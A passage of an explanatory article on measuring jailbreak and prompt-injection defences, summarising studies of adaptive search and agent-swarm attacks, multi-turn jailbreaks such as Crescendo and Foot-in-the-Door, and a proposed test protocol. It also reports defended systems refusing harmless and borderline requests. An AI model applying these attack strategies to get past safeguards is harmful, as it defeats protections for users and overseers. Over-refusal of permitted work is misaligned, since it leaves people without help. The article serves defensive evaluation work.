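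| Defence on GPT-5 Mini | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PromptGuard (a detector) | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% | 71% | 66% |
| Model Armor (a detector) | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| PIGuard (a detector) | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 0% | 47% | 76% |

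The fixed attack fails against every defence, and also against the model with no defence. The search attack shows differences between the defences. Spotlighting and PIGuard stop about the same number of attacks, but PIGuard also prevents the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. This ranking applies only to this attacker and this model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack beat Spotlighting 99% of the time and PIGuard 71% of the time.

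The search program succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, so a developer who looked only at the program's results might have wrongly concluded that the scenarios it failed were safe. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many different people, so an evaluation should include the number and variety of testers when it describes the budget.

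The contest also shows why success per submission is a poor measure. In one scenario, at most 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded on any of the six models. That figure averages over all submissions, including those from beginners, but a company has to worry about the best one.

### Stronger attackers, same defender

A year later, a Google DeepMind team that included some of the same researchers tested 100 invented scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an AI agent take an action unrelated to its task (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had 320 queries between them. The table shows how often two Gemini models withstood every attempt within the given number of queries.

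| Attacking model | Queries | Gemini 3.8 Flash resists | Gemini 4 Argon resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 34% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 10% | 66% |

Gemini 4 Argon's perfect score in the first row fell to 66% when the attacker was a better model with about twice as many queries. The defender was the same throughout, so a test result can go out of date just because attackers improve.

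Letting the attacker carry strategies from one goal to the next also made a large difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Gemini 4 Argon in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started each one from scratch, but in 5% when the attacker could store what had worked and use it in later scenarios. Many benchmarks treat goals as separate trials, which hides this kind of learning.

These tests concern prompt injection. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the company's safety classifiers and other external defences, so the percentages describe the models alone, not the products people use.

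### An attacker with little room to adapt

An adaptive attacker isn't necessarily a best responder. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that screen messages for fraud and can reject a message, ask a question or comply. It compared three attackers: one who sends only the final fraudulent message, one who replays a fixed conversation of up to four messages, and one who rewrites each message after the first based on the defender's last decision. Each test used 80 results, from two models and two sets of 20 cases.

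The main score is the share of fraud cases rejected by a given round, averaged over the rounds. A model that saw only the text scored 77.5% on single messages. It scored 84.7% on replayed conversations and 83.8% against the adaptive attacker, so adaptation seems to have made almost no difference.

The experiment's design explains much of this. The adaptive attacker opened with the same message as the replay, and a rejection ended the conversation. The defender rejected 77.5% of cases at that first message, so in most cases the attacker could not adapt. In the rest, the attacker learned only which of the three decisions the defender had made. A best responder would have changed the opening message or started a new conversation. The scoring method also partly explains why longer conversations scored higher, because each further message gives the defender another chance to reject, and the defender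 never loses credit for an earlier rejection.

When Jiang and colleagues gave the models a summary of the links between senders, organisations and past messages, the score on replayed fraud rose from 84.7% to 97.8%, but the share of harmless conversations rejected also rose, from 36% to 84%. A test without honest users would have missed the increase in rejections.

### Separating the attack from its budget and judge

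*MT-JailBench* shows how much an attack's reputation can depend on its budget and its judge. It ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful goals, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target model, then with at most ten exchanges and the same retry limits for every attack. For the last column, three judges also had to agree that the attack succeeded.

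| Attack on GPT-4o | Up to 50 exchanges, own judge | At most 10, own judge | At most 10, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moves from fourth place to first. Its small rise under the tighter limit may be chance or an effect of the changed settings. Most of Foot-in-the-Door's apparent success comes from a lenient judge. In the same study, a new attack that combined parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. A developer who had tested those 19 models with only the two published attacks would have underestimated what an attacker could do with the same ideas.

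The judge's accuracy matters more as the number of attempts grows, because its errors accumulate. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful. After 100 attempts on a goal that the attacker never achieves, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Someone therefore needs to check the first recorded success for each goal, or the results for large numbers of attempts will mostly reflect the judge's errors.

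The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two defences. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 attacks and 15 defences with single messages on 100 harmful goals. They report success for one run, in which the attacker tries each version of an attack once, and for all attempts within a query limit. One attack on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 15.7% of goals in a run of three queries and on 60% within 36 queries. The retry formula predicts 87% for the 12 runs that 36 queries allow, but it overestimates success when some goals are much harder than others.

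For the same attack on Vicuna, a small older model, which of two defences did better depended on whether success was measured per run or within 36 queries. Per run, the attack succeeded on 15.5% of goals against a detector that reads the reply and 24.8% against one that reads only the request. Within 36 queries, it succeeded on 65% against the reply detector and 57% against the request detector. A likely reason is that the model words its reply differently each time, so every retry gives the reply detector another chance to miss, while the request detector normally gives the same verdict on a repeated request.

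Account rules can produce a larger reversal. In an invented example, defence A lets 2% of attempts succeed and never blocks anyone. Defence B lets 6% succeed but closes an account after three failed attempts. Each attempt is independent, and the table gives the attacker's chance of at least one success.

| Most attempts he will make | Defence A | Defence B, one account | Defence B, new account after each closure |
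|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 6% | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| 30 | 45% | 17% | 84% |
| 100 | 87% | 17% | 99.8% |

A does better in a test with one attempt per goal, while B does much better in a test with 100 attempts from one account. If attackers can freely replace closed accounts, A is better for any number of attempts, but making 100 attempts against B then takes 34 accounts. A company could not choose between the defences using a single success rate, because it would have to know how many attempts its attackers can make and how many accounts they can get.

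### A test protocol

These results suggest that a company testing a refusal policy should first write down the whole policy and keep it unchanged until the test ends. The policy includes the model and its classifiers, what counts as a flag, when a session ends, when an account closes, how long flags last and which choices the system makes at random. The testers should know all of this. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. The company can require testers to keep the details confidential.

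*AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, clearly discloses what the attacker knew and how many evaluations the attacker had, so readers can judge the result accordingly. The attacker gets a description of the defence and a summary of what the defence blocked, and has 200 evaluations per case.

The session and account rules have to stay on during the test. If testers are exempt from bans, the company measures a policy it doesn't use, and the testers have no reason to avoid being flagged. But Luo and Han point out that stricter filters for repeat violators can make results differ from one run to the next. Testers should therefore record the state of each account and count every new account as part of the budget.

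The company should report results as one or more curves. Let F(t, n, a) be the share of goals achieved with at most t turns per session, n attempts in total and a accounts. The company could report F for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, once for a single account and once for as many accounts as the testers could open, along with the time and money spent. At each budget, it should report the most successful attack, since an attacker would choose that one. If testers combine several attacks, every attempt counts towards the budget. Practice runs count too, as does anything learned on earlier goals, because Kurakin and colleagues' results show how much a store of past successes can help.

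More attempts per goal don't make up for testing a small number of goals. If an attack achieves 10 of 100 goals, the true success rate over similar goals could plausibly be between about 5.5% and 17%, whether the attacker had ten attempts at each goal or ten thousand.

When the policy makes random choices, the test should redraw them as the deployed system would, whether for each request, session or account. Testers often fix the randomness so that they can repeat an experiment, but this can distort the result in either direction. The attacker may tailor a message to one draw that later users will never face, which overstates the risk. He also can't succeed by resending a message that failed, which understates the risk. After a success, testers should resend the same messages under fresh draws and report how often they still work.

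An evaluation should measure harm to honest users over whole sessions, because the defender has more chances to make a mistake in a long conversation. In the fraud study, the model that saw only the text had rejected 21% of harmless conversations after one message and 36% by the end. The test users should also be able to answer a question or rephrase after a refusal, as real people do, whereas Jiang and colleagues' harmless conversations followed a fixed script.

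An evaluation should report separate results for borderline users, such as security workers and clinicians, because a general quality score can rise even when the system refuses more harmless requests. The combination of defences that Luo and Han recommend for security-critical systems slightly improved GPT-5.4-mini's score on a general test of answer quality, but it also made the system refuse 7.6% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The model alone had refused none of them.

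After each update to the policy, the company should rerun the old attacks to check whether the repairs work, and give the attackers time to adapt to the new version to see whether they find other weaknesses. If the company repairs a weakness during a test, it needs to report results for the two versions separately. It should also retest an unchanged policy when much stronger attacking models appear.

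### What companies and researchers report

Published figures cover parts of this protocol. The refusal rate OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra comes from rerunning old jailbreaks. It allows a fair comparison with the previous model but doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by adapting to Astra.

Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's newer classifiers and found one high-risk weakness. This is not a success rate of one in 198,000, because many attackers could use the same weakness for many goals, and most of the attempts may have come from people who never got close to it. Anthropic's refusal rate for honest users is stronger evidence because it comes from a month of real traffic. However, it is an average, and the rate could be much higher among biologists or security workers.

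Davies measures the time needed to break a model, which amounts to one point on the success curve. This is easier to interpret than a success rate when testers eventually break every system, but it depends on the testers' skill and prior knowledge.

Kurakin and colleagues cite a Google safety report in which attacks taken from a public contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Their own attacker succeeded in 34% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 320 queries. The two tests use different goals, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap, but it is still a reason not to treat a low success rate on transferred attacks as a measure of security. Kurakin and colleagues come closer to the protocol by reporting two budgets and several attackers, but they don't report how the defended models treat harmless requests that look suspicious.

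Researchers who propose defences have also begun to test them against adaptive attackers. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tests its defence against a language model that reads each reply and revises its next attempt. But according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), developers of defences that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model still test them on fixed sets of attacks, as developers of earlier defences did.

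### When a fixed test is enough

Fixed tests remain useful because they are easy to run and repeat. A company can rerun thousands of old attacks after every small change and find out within hours whether the update has reopened a gap. Software engineers call this a regression test. The old and new versions of the system receive identical messages, so a large difference in results comes from the change in the system rather than from differences in the tester's performance.

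Adaptive tests are much harder to repeat than fixed tests, which give outsiders at least a common, if limited, basis for comparing models. Kurakin and colleagues note that outsiders can rerun almost none of the published adaptive attackers on a new model, because most research teams withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. Against a Gemini model with its external defences switched on, the one open-source attacker they could use succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, and their own succeeded in 6 within 25 queries.

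If an old attack in a fixed test still works, the defence has failed. Fixed tests can therefore serve as a first screen, with adaptive testing reserved for defences that pass. They also give a rough idea of the risk from people who copy published jailbreaks and give up if these fail. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against such unsophisticated attackers, even though a determined attacker gets past them.

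Fixed test sets work best for honest users, who don't change their questions to defeat a new classifier. A collection of real sessions from many professions stays informative for a long time if the company adds new subjects and doesn't tune its safeguards to those sessions. The company should also reserve some old attacks for testing, because once developers train on an attack, a high refusal rate may only show that the model has learned to recognise it.
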